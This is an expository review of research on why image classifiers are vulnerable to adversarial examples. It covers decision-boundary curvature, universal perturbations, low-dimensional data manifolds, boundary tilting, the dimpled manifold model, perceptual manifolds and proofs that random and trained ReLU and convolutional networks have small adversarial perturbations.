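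They tested this on a small CIFAR-10 network by averaging the curvature around 100 training images and keeping the directions with the largest positive values. Random vectors from the subspace spanned by these directions fooled the network on nearly 85% of validation images. Unrestricted random noise has to be five times as long to fool it on most of them. The original method achieved a similar rate but needed at least 2,000 training images. Vectors from the subspace used in the flat explanation fooled the network less often. The high-curvature subspace contains many very different universal perturbations, which would also explain why training a network to resist some of them had not made it much more robust.

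In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) found that networks rely on these same directions to classify ordinary images. Moving an image either way along a positively curved direction raised the score of one class until the network assigned the image to it. For example, adding a faint diamond pattern to a picture of a deer made the network classify it as a frog. Moving along negatively curved directions pushed images out of a class, while moving along flat ones had almost no effect. Jetley and colleagues conclude that a defence that suppresses the network's response to these directions must also reduce accuracy. This conclusion applies to networks after ordinary training and doesn't rule out a network that has learned to use other directions.

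### How many directions reach the boundary

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, counted the mutually perpendicular directions in which an attack succeeds. If the boundary is flat and lies at distance m from the input, a step of length ρ can cross it in any direction whose angle to the shortest path has a cosine of at least m/ρ. The squares of these cosines sum to at most 1 over any set of mutually perpendicular directions, so at most (ρ/m)² of the directions can work. Even a flat boundary therefore allows up to 25 when the step is five times the distance to the boundary.

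For a fully connected network on MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 such directions with steps of length 5, and about 25 of them also fooled a second network. Random mixtures of these directions, scaled to the same length, fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in small pockets, and the overlap between the two networks' adversarial regions would explain why adversarial examples transfer. For two convolutional networks, which process images patch by patch, they found only 15 directions, of which about two transferred.

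These counts depend on the step length as well as on the network. By the formula for a flat boundary, halving the step would leave about 11 of the 44 directions, and a step of length 5 is large for MNIST. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026), Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues also object that Tramèr and colleagues forced pixel values back into the permitted range after choosing the directions, which tilts them. When Paiton and colleagues repeated the procedure on 100 MNIST images, no pair of directions was exactly perpendicular. The success of the random mixtures depends less on exact right angles than the counts do.

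Paiton and colleagues kept both the right angles and the pixel limits as constraints in their search. It looks for the shortest perturbation that causes an error, then the shortest one perpendicular to the first, then the shortest one perpendicular to both, and so on. The search is greedy, meaning it makes the best choice it can at each step without revising earlier ones. They ran it on 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, and stopped after finding 50 directions for each image. They compared a 50-layer network trained in the ordinary way with an adversarially trained copy.

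The table converts their accuracy figures into the share of the 100 images for which the search reached the boundary within a given Euclidean distance.

| Training | Distance | 1st direction | 2nd direction | 5th direction | 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 46% | 34% | 17% | 12% |
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 98% | 95% | 92% | 89% |
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
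| Adversarial | 0.5 | 28% | 7% | 4% | 4% |
| Adversarial | 1 | 60% | 40% | 28% | 19% |
| Adversarial | 2 | 97% | 94% | 85% | 81% |

For the ordinary network, a perturbation of length 0.25 almost always succeeded in the best direction and still succeeded on 89% of images in the tenth direction. The distance to the boundary grew fastest over the first few directions and more slowly after that. The changes to the images were hard to see even in the fiftieth direction, while for the adversarially trained network they became noticeable at about the twentieth.

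A single flat boundary cannot easily produce this result. If the first perturbation follows the shortest path to a flat boundary, every direction perpendicular to that perturbation runs parallel to the boundary and never reaches it. If the search misses the shortest path, the sum of squares still limits how many perpendicular directions can reach the boundary nearby, so finding ten within 0.25 requires a margin of at most 0.079. For at least 43 of the 100 images, the search found ten directions within 0.25 but no boundary within 0.1. Either it overestimated the margins of those images by more than a quarter, or the boundary around them is not a single flat surface. It may curve around the image, or several other classes may each have a boundary close to it. Paiton and colleagues did find several wrong classes around typical images.

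They also checked the space between the directions by drawing 100 random mixtures in each subspace and searching along each for the boundary. The average distance rose smoothly as they added dimensions, although in a minority of cases the boundary was much further away between two directions than along either. They take this as evidence against isolated adversarial examples and sharp protrusions of the boundary. But they left out mixtures that reached the boundary only beyond the permitted pixel range, which could be as many as 60% for the ordinary network. The averages therefore describe only the directions that reach the boundary within that range, and many of the others may point away from it.

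Paiton and colleagues describe their MNIST results as largely consistent with those for CIFAR-10, but the distance to the boundary grows much faster from one direction to the next on MNIST. For an ordinary MNIST network, a perturbation of length 2 succeeded on 98% of images in the first direction but only about 15% in the fifth. The corresponding success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 98% to 92%. The search also found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the MNIST images, probably because many of their pixels are already fully black or white and can only be made lighter or only darker. The slow growth on CIFAR-10 may therefore not extend beyond small colour photographs.

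### Which way the boundary bends

Paiton and colleagues measured curvature for 50 of the images and ten directions each. They compared the curvature at boundary points between an image and its adversarial example with the curvature at boundary points between two test images. The mean curvature was larger in magnitude near the adversarial examples, and every point had some positive and some negative principal curvatures. The boundary was much more curved within the subspaces the attack found than within random subspaces. This agrees with Fawzi and colleagues' description of a few strongly curved directions among many flat ones.

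The studies agree less clearly on the sign of the average curvature. Fawzi and colleagues report a bias towards negative curvature near natural images, but their definitions conflict. Their formula subtracts the rival class's score from that of the image's own class. For a spherical boundary of radius R around the image, it gives −1/R, so negative curvature would mean that the boundary wraps around the image. Their method for detecting adversarial examples subtracts the scores in the opposite order but still treats images with low values as unaltered, so there negative curvature would mean that the boundary bulges towards the image. The text of the preprint, *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017), gives natural images a negative average, while its table lists a positive one for 97% and 94% of them on the two networks.

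Paiton and colleagues also found that the boundary's curvature near the inputs of ordinary networks is negative on average. They describe positive curvature as a boundary "bowing inward" towards the input, which could mean that it bulges towards the input or wraps round it. But they add that the boundary point nearest an input can have positive curvature only if the radius of curvature exceeds the distance to the input. That restriction applies only to a boundary that wraps round the input, because if the radius were smaller, another point on the boundary would be nearer. A negative average should therefore mean that the boundary on balance bulges towards the input.

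This doesn't contradict the explanation of universal perturbations, because a boundary can bulge on average and still wrap round the input in a few directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues selected their subspace for its positive curvature. The sign of the average curvature matters for random noise, which moves an input a little in every direction at once. Such noise reaches a boundary sooner if the boundary wraps round the input on average, and later if it bulges, than if it is flat. If the bulging is real, curvature is a less likely reason for the unexpectedly frequent errors in Sutton and colleagues' noise tests.

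Paiton and colleagues argue that earlier formulas for curvature were wrong. They tested the formulas on spheres, where the correct curvature is 1/R for radius R. The test ignores sign, so it cannot show whether a formula gets the sign right. For a sphere of radius 1, a 2016 formula by Poole and colleagues had an average error of 0.5 in two dimensions, 0.2 in five and 0.1 in ten. These errors are less damaging than they appear, because the formula returns an extra zero for the normal direction, and one extra zero among n otherwise correct values would produce exactly these errors. The formula that Paiton and colleagues attribute to Moosavi-Dezfooli did far worse, but it differs from Poole's only in leaving the gradient unnormalised. Paiton and colleagues concede that the earlier studies may still have computed the right values in practice.

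Seen from an adversarial example just across the boundary, a bulge in the surface becomes a hollow, so the curvature changes sign whichever sign convention is used. Fawzi and colleagues used this change to tell adversarial images from unaltered ones with more than 95% accuracy on GoogLeNet, and recovered the original label for 92% of the altered images. On another network, VGG-19, they recovered only 74%. The detection method also became less accurate when they multiplied the perturbations by 2 or 5, because the altered images then lay further from the surface they had crossed.

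### What adversarial training changes

In Paiton and colleagues' measurements, adversarial training moved the boundary several times further from the inputs. The median distance in the first direction was between 0.1 and 0.25 for the ordinary network and between 0.5 and 1 for the adversarially trained one. A larger network with a different design gave similar results, so the training method mattered much more than the design. Tramèr and colleagues found a much smaller effect on MNIST in 2017. They measured the gap between the boundaries of an undefended network and a second network, along directions computed on the first. Adversarially training the second network increased the average gap only from 0.32 to 0.63, so perturbations of length 5 still crossed both boundaries.

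Adversarial training also flattened the boundary, most strongly close to the images and in the directions that attacks use. The change was small in random subspaces, where there was little curvature to remove. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report that penalising the curvature of the loss during ordinary training can make a network about as robust as adversarial training does, which suggests that flattening contributes to robustness. The curvature of the loss is related to that of the boundary, but a loss can change almost linearly around an image while the boundary is still close.

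Adversarial training also changed which wrong classes were near an image. Paiton and colleagues measured the variety of these classes with entropy, which is zero if every direction leads to the same class and higher if the directions are spread over many. For the 50-layer network, adversarial training raised the entropy for eight of the ten classes, including cats (from 1.56 to 1.97) and deer (from 1.41 to 1.98), but lowered it for birds and ships. For the larger network, it raised the entropy for only six. They infer that closeness in the input space corresponds less to similarity of meaning after adversarial training. Their example images are partly evidence against this, since the perturbations that made the robust network classify ships as cars included shapes like wheels.

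### The size of the boundary

A boundary with many folds has a larger surface than a smooth one. In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) estimate the size of this surface. They call it volume, but it corresponds to surface area in three dimensions. Thickening a surface by a small distance t on both sides gives a layer whose volume is about 2t times the surface's area. So they draw random points, use the fast gradient sign method to test whether each lies within t of the boundary, and calculate the area from the share that do. They sample three regions: the whole input space, the space around the training data, and the space around points between the training classes.

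One study varied dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units, in networks trained on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10. Convolutional networks with smaller boundaries were more accurate on test data. For fully connected networks, the relation was less stable and depended on the data and the training procedure.

A boundary can have little area because it is flat, yet still pass right beside every training image. So the result supports a link between smoothness and clean accuracy more than one between smoothness and robustness. The attack is also weak and gives only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, so any boundary it misses lowers the estimated area. Burfitt and colleagues note that in networks trained well past their best test loss, the slope often vanishes at points far from the boundary, and the attack then fails more often. Comparisons between such networks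 may partly reflect how well the attack works on each.

### What a flat picture and a small sample leave out

Diagrams of decision boundaries usually show a two-dimensional slice of input space through an image, and their appearance depends on the choice of slice. In a random plane, the boundary looks much too far away, for the same reason that random noise seldom reaches it. If one axis follows the shortest path to the boundary, the distance is right, but the curvature still depends on the other axis. Suppose the boundary curves with a radius of two margins in ten principal directions and is flat in the other 3,061. If the other axis is random, the boundary has, on average, the curvature of a circle with a radius of more than 600 margins, which looks like a straight line, but if it is one of the ten curved directions, the boundary appears as a tight arc. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues show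 slices through the same neighborhood in which one looks flat, another strongly curved and another empty.

A slice can also make a connected region look disconnected, just as a cut across both arms of a horseshoe shows two separate discs. So what looks like an isolated pocket in a diagram may connect to a larger region outside the plane. Methods that project all the data onto a plane, instead of slicing through the space, can also draw distant points on the same spot.

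Paiton and colleagues avoid some of these problems by measuring in up to 50 dimensions, but that is only 1.6% of the dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. They also chose those dimensions because the boundary is near along them, so we can't tell from the results what share of all directions is dangerous. Every measured distance is an upper bound on the true one, and a different choice of early directions might have led to more directions in which the boundary is near. In a 50-dimensional subspace, 100 random mixtures would miss a gap or spike that takes up 0.1% of the directions about nine times in ten.

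The choice of images also limits the conclusions. Paiton and colleagues used only images that both networks classified correctly, and ten per class are too few to find rare images with exceptionally small margins, like those Jung and Szyller planted. They trained each network only once on CIFAR-10, relying on five runs on MNIST to show that chance in training matters little. None of their images was larger than 32 × 32 pixels, so they did not test whether the number of near directions grows with resolution.

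## Directions in which the training data do not vary

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar colours, so photographs fill very little of the space of possible images. Many researchers assume that photographs lie on or near a data manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. If so, boundaries may run so close to photographs because training fixes the boundary along the manifold, where the examples are, and leaves it almost unconstrained elsewhere.

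The dimension k of a manifold is the number of independent directions in which a point can move while staying on it. In an n-dimensional space, the manifold's codimension, n − k, is the number of independent directions leading off it. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, calculated how many directions account for most of the variance in two standard image datasets. In CIFAR-10, 98 of the 3,072 directions account for 90% of the variance and 216 account for 95%. In MNIST, 86 of the 784 directions account for 90% and 153 account for 95%. The remaining 5% is spread thinly over the other directions, so the images lie near a low-dimensional subspace but not exactly in it.

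### Two parallel lines

Suppose class A consists of the points (t, 0, 0) and class B of the points (t, 0, 2), with t running from −10 to 10. Each class is a line segment in three-dimensional space, so it has dimension 1 and codimension 2. The x₂ and x₃ directions are both perpendicular to the segments, but moving away from one class along x₃ can reach the other class, while moving along x₂ reaches no data.

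The boundary x₃ = 1 gives every point a margin of 1. But x₃ + bx₂ = 1 also classifies both lines perfectly for any b, because x₂ is zero at every data point. Its margin is 1/√(1 + b²), or about 0.1 when b is 10. The shortest step from (0, 0, 0) to that boundary is (0, 0.099, 0.0099), almost entirely along x₂. Classifiers with b = 0 and b = 10 would give the same labels to any further training or test points from the two lines.

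When there are many unused directions, the margin can be small even if the boundary tilts only slightly in each of them. If the two lines lie in 3,072 dimensions and the boundary has a weight of only 0.1 on each of the 3,070 unused coordinates, the margin falls to 0.18.

Gradient descent doesn't remove the weights on unused directions, those in which every training input is zero, as Melamed and colleagues proved for networks with one hidden layer. The gradient of the loss with respect to a hidden unit's weights is a multiple of the input, so if x₂ = 0 in every training input, the weight on x₂ keeps its random starting value. If ℓ of the n directions are unused and a fraction a of the hidden units is active at an input, the slope of the score in the unused directions is very probably at least √(aℓ/2n). With half the units active and nearly all directions unused, that is about 0.5. The length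 of a typical input grows as √n, but the scores of the inputs nearest the boundary grow much more slowly, because training almost stops once the scores are large. A step in the unused directions that is short compared with the input should therefore be enough to change the classification.

A slope at one point doesn't prove that the boundary is near, so Melamed and colleagues also constructed a perturbation that provably crosses it. The perturbation points in the same direction for every input in the subspace. The proof requires at least 32(m − 1)log(m²n) unused directions for m hidden units, so it covers at most eight units when n is 3,072. They describe this requirement as a limitation of the proof technique.

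To test the cause directly, Melamed and colleagues projected MNIST onto 32 dimensions and trained three-layer networks whose first-layer weights started smaller than usual. This moved the boundary farther from the data in the unused directions and made unrestricted attacks harder, but hardly changed the distance to the boundary along the data. Weight decay, a penalty that shrinks all weights at every step, also reduces the weights left over from initialization in the unused directions. The data in these experiments lay exactly in a flat subspace, and the paper leaves curved manifolds as an open problem. In photographs, the minor directions have a little variance, so training does act on those weights, but only weakly.

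### Boundary tilting

A small amount of variance in a direction can make a classifier more vulnerable than no variance would, because the classifier can overfit to it. Tanay and Griffin measured the angle between a linear boundary and the boundary halfway between the two classes' average images. Tilting the boundary along a direction of low variance brings it close to the data while changing very few labels. In their example, the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in the other. Increasing the tilt from 9° to 81° along the second direction changes 0.2% of the labels but reduces a typical input's distance from the boundary from 99% to 16% of its untilted value.

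To show why training would produce such a tilt, they returned to their two classes of half-black and half-white images and replaced 5% of the images with pure noise. A classifier can get more than half of the noise images right only by memorising them. A support vector machine that tolerated some training errors had a boundary tilted by about 3°, while one that had to fit every training image had a boundary tilted by 87° and was fooled by barely visible perturbations that looked like noise. On MNIST 3s and 7s, weakening the regularisation (the penalty that discourages overfitting) increased the tilt from about 4° to 83°, and the error rate on test digits was lowest in between.

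The overfitted classifiers used directions of low variance but not those of zero variance. A support vector machine's weight vector is a combination of training images, so it has no component in directions where the training images don't vary. Initial weights that remain after training are therefore a separate cause of weak points from overfitting, and a network can have both problems.

If tilting comes from overfitting, suitable regularisation should prevent severe tilting. It did so for linear classifiers working directly on pixels, but failed after a common preprocessing step that rescales every direction to equal variance. The resulting classifier had a test error of 1.5%, but a perturbation of length around 10⁻¹⁸ could change its answer. Tanay and Griffin suspected that deep networks suffer from a nonlinear form of tilting, mainly because their adversarial perturbations look like those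 of linear classifiers, and said that nobody knew how to regularise such networks effectively. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training regularises them by removing the tilt along low-variance directions. That would explain why adversarial examples for adversarially trained networks lie closer to the manifold.

### Tubes around the manifold

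Adversarial training can remove some of the boundary's freedom, and how much depends on the codimension. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) defines a classifier as robust at radius ε if it correctly classifies every point within ε of each class's manifold. Around a line in three-dimensional space, these points form a cylinder. In n-dimensional space, they form an n-dimensional tube, however few dimensions the data have.

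Adversarial training covers only balls of radius ε around the training points. If such balls touch end to end along a line, they fill two thirds of the tube of radius ε around the line in three dimensions, but only 2.3% of it in 3,072 dimensions. If a square grid of balls covers a flat two-dimensional manifold in 3,072 dimensions, the balls fill at most 0.1% of the region within ε of the manifold. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved an upper bound on this share for a k-dimensional manifold in n dimensions. For a fixed number of training points, the bound shrinks in proportion to (n − k)^(−k/2).

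These figures limit what training on the balls can guarantee, but a network may still classify the rest of the tube correctly. In the example of the two lines, a network that learned the boundary x₃ = 1 would be right throughout both tubes up to a radius of 1. High codimension also doesn't make every classifier fragile. A nearest neighbour classifier, for example, gives each input the label of the closest training point. A step along x₂ adds the same amount to the squared distance from every training point, so it never changes the label.

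Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks to separate two circles of radius 1 and 3 in the same plane, then repeated this with more and more unused dimensions. The networks became steadily easier to attack, while a nearest neighbour classifier correctly classified almost all of the resulting adversarial examples. In a second problem, with two parallel planes a distance of 2 apart, adversarial training at radius 1 still left adversarial examples well within that radius, and these were closer to the data when there were more unused dimensions. Increasing the number of training points from 450 to 6,498 made the networks more robust, but a nearest neighbour classifier with 450 points was still more robust. The comparison somewhat favours nearest neighbours, because the attacks targeted the networks. On MNIST, an attack designed for the nearest neighbour classifier succeeded against it.

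The angles of the perturbations are weaker evidence. With a codimension of 500, 93% of perturbations lay within 10° of perpendicular to the circle, but more than 99.9% of random vectors would. With a codimension of 1, the figure was 88%, compared with 11% for random vectors, but in that case the only perpendicular direction leads to the other circle. The experiments show that unused dimensions make these networks more vulnerable, but the angles don't show that attacks favour those dimensions.

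### The dimpled manifold model

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose that the boundary runs alongside the manifold almost everywhere. They picture the data as a horizontal sheet floating in a cube, with clusters of two classes scattered across it. In their simulation, the boundary lay almost flat along the sheet, dipping just below the clusters of one class and rising just above those of the other. It did not form the vertical walls between clusters that one might expect.

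In the dimpled manifold model, training has two phases. The clinging phase quickly brings the decision boundary close to the manifold, the low-dimensional sheet near which the training examples lie. If the boundary starts well above the manifold, all the examples beneath it get the same label, and correcting the wrong ones pulls it down; corrections pull it up if it starts below. In the slower dimpling phase, training bends the boundary around the examples to put each on the correct side. When the classifier's score changes steeply perpendicular to the manifold, shallow dimples are enough to fit the labels, but a short step in that direction is then also enough to change the answer.

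The model predicts that the distance to the boundary will fall early in training and then level off. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images fell over the first few passes through the training data and then fluctuated, although it was already small before training. The model also predicts that adversarial training will deepen the dimples and that the shortest perturbations will point off the manifold, which is why they look like noise rather than the target class.

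To test the last prediction, Shamir and colleagues used autoencoders, networks that compress an image into k numbers and then reconstruct it. Changing each of the k numbers slightly gave them k directions along the approximate manifold. They confined an attack either to those directions or to perpendicular ones. The table gives the average length of the successful perturbations as a multiple of the length for an unrestricted attack. For comparison, it includes √(n/k), the multiple that Fawzi and colleagues' formula gives for an attack confined to a random k-dimensional subspace.

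| Images | n | k | Attack along the manifold | Attack off the manifold | Random subspace, √(n/k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 3.6 | 1.03 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 6.2 | 1.01 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 5.7 | 1.02 | 6.5 |

Restricting an attack to the manifold makes it much harder, but restricting it to a random subspace of the same dimension would have a similar effect. CIFAR-10 was the only dataset on which the manifold hindered the attacker more than a random subspace would. The unrestricted perturbations show the same pattern. On CIFAR-10 they were 5.6 times as long as their component along the manifold, compared with 4.9 times for a random vector, and on ImageNet they were 5.5 times as long, compared with 6.5. A boundary whose orientation was unrelated to the manifold would give much the same results, so these measurements are weak evidence that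 the boundary clings to the manifold.

The approximation of the manifold is also rough. Shamir and colleagues report an average distance of 7.9 between a CIFAR-10 image and its reconstruction, about 26 times the length of an unrestricted perturbation. The k directions may still be roughly right, since perturbations along them changed images in ways that made sense to a viewer. One that changed the predicted digit from 8 to 2 began to open the loops of the 8. Shamir and colleagues consider their model compatible with the idea that networks rely on non-robust features, patterns that help predict the label but that people don't notice.

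### Adversarial examples on the manifold

The main objection to all three accounts is that adversarial examples also exist on the manifold. Gilmer and colleagues had found them on their concentric spheres, where the attacker had to stay on the data's surface. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) looked for them in images. They define an on-manifold adversarial example as a point on the manifold that the classifier mislabels even though its original label is still the most probable.

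One experiment used a data set with a known manifold, made by randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts. An attack could then search over these transformations instead of over pixels, so every image it produced was a genuine letter from the same distribution. It found errors, but much less easily than an ordinary attack. For handwritten characters and pictures of clothing, where the manifold is unknown, a generative network for each class approximated it. A person would recognise the on-manifold changes, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover.

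Stutz and colleagues reply to the objection by treating the two kinds of error as different problems. As they increased the number of training images from 250 to 40,000, the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell along with the test error, so they regard these adversarial examples as ordinary failures to generalise. The success rate of attacks not restricted to the manifold barely changed, except when they used adversarial training. We would expect this from the example of the two lines, since more points on the lines place no limit on b.

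They also found that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold almost at right angles. Moving such an example to the nearest point on the letter manifold nearly always recovered the original image. This is limited evidence, because in 784 dimensions a random vector is also almost perpendicular to a manifold with six transformation parameters. Changing the amount of training data provided better evidence, because it affected one kind of vulnerability and not the other.

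Khoury and Hadfield-Menell respond to the sphere experiments by noting that those spheres were undersampled, whereas their own networks had adversarial examples even when the manifold was densely sampled. The distances measured by Shamir and colleagues also suggest that on-manifold examples exist but are several times further away than off-manifold ones. Together, these replies support the manifold accounts as explanations of the smallest perturbations, but not the claim that all adversarial examples lie off the manifold.

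### Perceptual manifolds

A network assigns labels even to images that are far from any photograph, often with great confidence. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) define the perceptual manifold of a class as the set of all images to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. They argue that this set has far too many dimensions, and that this is why every image lies close to every class.

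To sample the set, they start from an image of uniform random noise and follow the gradient that raises the probability of the chosen class, keeping all pixel values within their range. They stop as soon as the probability passes the threshold. From up to a million such samples they calculate the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²),

where λ₁ to λₙ are the variances along the samples' principal directions. If only one direction has any variance, the ratio is 1. If all n have equal variance, it is n.

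The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy, compared with about 10 for the natural images in a class. A second estimate, which compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural images. An ordinary ImageNet network had a participation ratio of more than 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images.

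The result also holds beyond networks trained on fixed labels. The same method applied to CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text, gave more than 135,000 dimensions both for phrases such as "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters. Salvatore and colleagues call the gap between networks and people exponential misalignment because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension.

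They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of defences. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower participation ratios, but even the most robust had ratios of about 250. Their perceptual manifolds were also further from random images, with an average squared distance that rose from almost zero for the networks with the highest ratios to about 600 for those with the lowest. ImageNet networks showed the same trends. Most samples looked like static, but in the most robust networks, samples from a few classes with low ratios were recognisable as animals. In one of these networks, the ratio was 80 for deer, 133 for dogs and 140 for horses.

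A simple model connects dimension with distance. Let the perceptual manifold be a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions, centred at a random point of the n-dimensional cube. The difference between two random points in the cube has a variance of 1/6 in each coordinate. The ellipsoid can't reach into the n − d directions perpendicular to it, and each of these adds 1/6 to the expected squared distance from a random image. Within its own d directions, the image lies about √(d/6) from the centre, and only the part beyond the ellipsoid's effective radius R counts. The expected squared distance is therefore roughly

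(n − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)².

In simulations with n = 3,072 and radii between 6 and 30, the squared distance fell from about 500 for ellipsoids with few dimensions to about 50 for those with all 3,072.

### From dimension to closeness

In this model, the distance to a set depends on the set's size as well as its dimension, so a small set can be far away even if it has all 3,072 dimensions. In that case, the first term is zero and only the radius R matters. If R were 1, the squared distance would be about 468, not much less than the 512 between two random points.

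A perceptual manifold, the set of images that a network assigns to a class with a probability above 0.9, has the same dimension n as the input space, whatever the network. The probability changes continuously with the input, so if an image exceeds the threshold, all sufficiently similar images do too, and the set contains a small n-dimensional neighbourhood of each of its points. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples' variance is spread over the directions. If ten directions have a variance of 1 and the other 3,062 have a variance of 0.001, the ratio is about 17, although the samples vary in all 3,072.

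The sampling method also links the ratio to the distance. A million images of pure uniform noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063 at CIFAR-10 size, almost the same as the standard network's 3,060, and about 130,800 at ImageNet size, also close to the reported value. If the search has to move noise images only slightly to pass the threshold, the samples remain almost pure noise and the ratio stays high, but it falls if the search has to move them far and in similar directions. A short distance can therefore produce a high ratio, which is the reverse of the proposed explanation.

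The correlation across the 18 networks doesn't show whether the ratio affects robustness or the reverse. Their developers hadn't trained any of them specifically to reduce the dimension of its perceptual manifolds, and adversarial training could have changed both the ratio and the robustness. The relation is also loose within networks. One with a robust accuracy of 43% had a ratio of 3,016 for frogs, nearly as high as that of the standard network, which had no robustness. A direct test would lower the ratio without adversarial training and then measure robust accuracy.

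Distances from random images might not apply to photographs, so Salvatore and colleagues repeated the search for the truck perceptual manifold, starting from natural images of other classes. Across the networks, these distances correlated strongly with those from random images and were always slightly shorter. Random images are therefore a reasonable substitute for photographs in this measurement, at least for trucks.

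The margin, however, is the distance to the nearest point with any other label, not to a confident "truck". The confidence threshold is also harder for robust networks to reach, because they typically give only 60–70% confidence to test images they classify correctly, compared with 95% or more for standard networks. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is measured under changes of up to 8/255 per value, which have a squared length of at most 3. The most robust of the networks whose samples Salvatore and colleagues illustrate still misclassifies 29% of test images under changes of that size, including those it gets wrong without an attack. For networks like this one, the average squared distance from a random image to a class's perceptual manifold is in the hundreds.

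## How training and model size bring the boundary close

In the manifold accounts, unused directions and tilted boundaries depend on how the training data lie in the input space, but a network can have adversarial examples before it has seen any data. In a network with random weights, a short step along the gradient of its score usually changes its answer. Training can move the boundary away from the data, but it often produces a solution that leaves the boundary close, even when more robust solutions exist.

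### Networks with random weights

Let d be the number of input dimensions (n in the earlier formulas), and consider a linear score w·x, where w has length 1 and a random direction. If each value of the input x is about 1 in size, x has length about √d. Only about 1/√d of that length lies along w, for the same reason that random noise barely moves an input towards a boundary. The score is therefore typically about 1, which puts x about 1 away from the boundary w·x = 0. With 3,072 dimensions, the input has length about 55, but a step of about 1 is typically enough to cross the boundary. For inputs of any length, the distance is of order ‖x‖/√d.

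Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved nearly the same for networks with several layers of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. For most random choices of weights, moving an input x along the slope of the score by a distance of order ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, reverses the score's sign. The proof requires each layer to be much narrower than the one before, but it holds for any distribution of inputs, including those for which a robust classifier exists. The vulnerability therefore comes from the network rather than from the distribution of the data, which is the cause in the arguments from concentration of measure.

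Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, gave a simpler argument for networks with one hidden layer. For an input of length √d, it has three steps:

1. The score is small. It is a sum of contributions with random signs, which mostly cancel, so its size is about 1 however many hidden units there are.
2. The slope is large. Along the gradient, the contributions add up instead of cancelling, so the score changes by about 1 per unit of distance.
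3. The slope changes slowly. If the hidden units respond smoothly, a step of length 1 changes the slope by only about 1/√d, apart from logarithmic factors. With 3,072 dimensions, that is about 2%.

A step of length about 1 is therefore enough to reverse the sign of the score. Over distances much shorter than √d, the network is almost linear, as Goodfellow and colleagues had supposed from their experiments. Bubeck and colleagues add that for ReLU units the attacker can use the same direction for every input, which makes it a universal perturbation. Their proof doesn't cover networks whose width grows exponentially with d.

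Montanari and Wu removed the remaining restrictions on width in 2023, but only for fully connected networks. Daniely proved in 2025 that adversarial examples also exist for convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in an image, but the proof put them at a greater distance and gave no method for finding them. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) reduced the distance to order ‖x‖/√d and showed that one gradient step finds an adversarial example with a probability of at least 95%.

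Daniely and Mehalel's proof follows the same three steps. Suppose the score is at most a, the slope at the input is at least C, and the slope changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. The slope then stays at least 2C/3 over that distance, so the score falls by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a, and its sign changes. The hard part was showing that the slope changes slowly when the weights repeat across positions. They did this by splitting each layer into its spatial frequencies, because the layer acts on each frequency separately. They assume a fixed number of layers, smooth hidden units and widths that don't grow much from layer to layer.

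### From random weights to trained ones

Training starts from random weights, and in directions that the data don't use, some of those weights never change. In the directions that the data do use, training aligns the weights with the inputs. The contributions to the score then no longer cancel, so the first step of the argument fails. In the linear example, if w pointed along x, the score would be √d and the boundary would be 55 away instead of 1. This is Tanay and Griffin's objection that the lead can grow with the dimension too. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, likewise warn that properties of random networks may not hold after training.

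In a small test, Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones, after scaling every image to a length of 28 so that ‖x‖/√d was 1. For most of the 1,000 images they attacked, the answer changed within a few units of the original image. The trained networks were therefore about as fragile as the theory for random networks would suggest. But all the images had the same number of pixels, d, so the test can't show whether this distance changes with d as the theory predicts.

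### The solution that gradient descent prefers

Many settings of a network's weights can fit the same training data, and a training method tends to reach some of them rather than others. Researchers call this tendency the method's implicit bias. Vardi and colleagues proved that this bias can lead to a fragile network even when a robust one exists.

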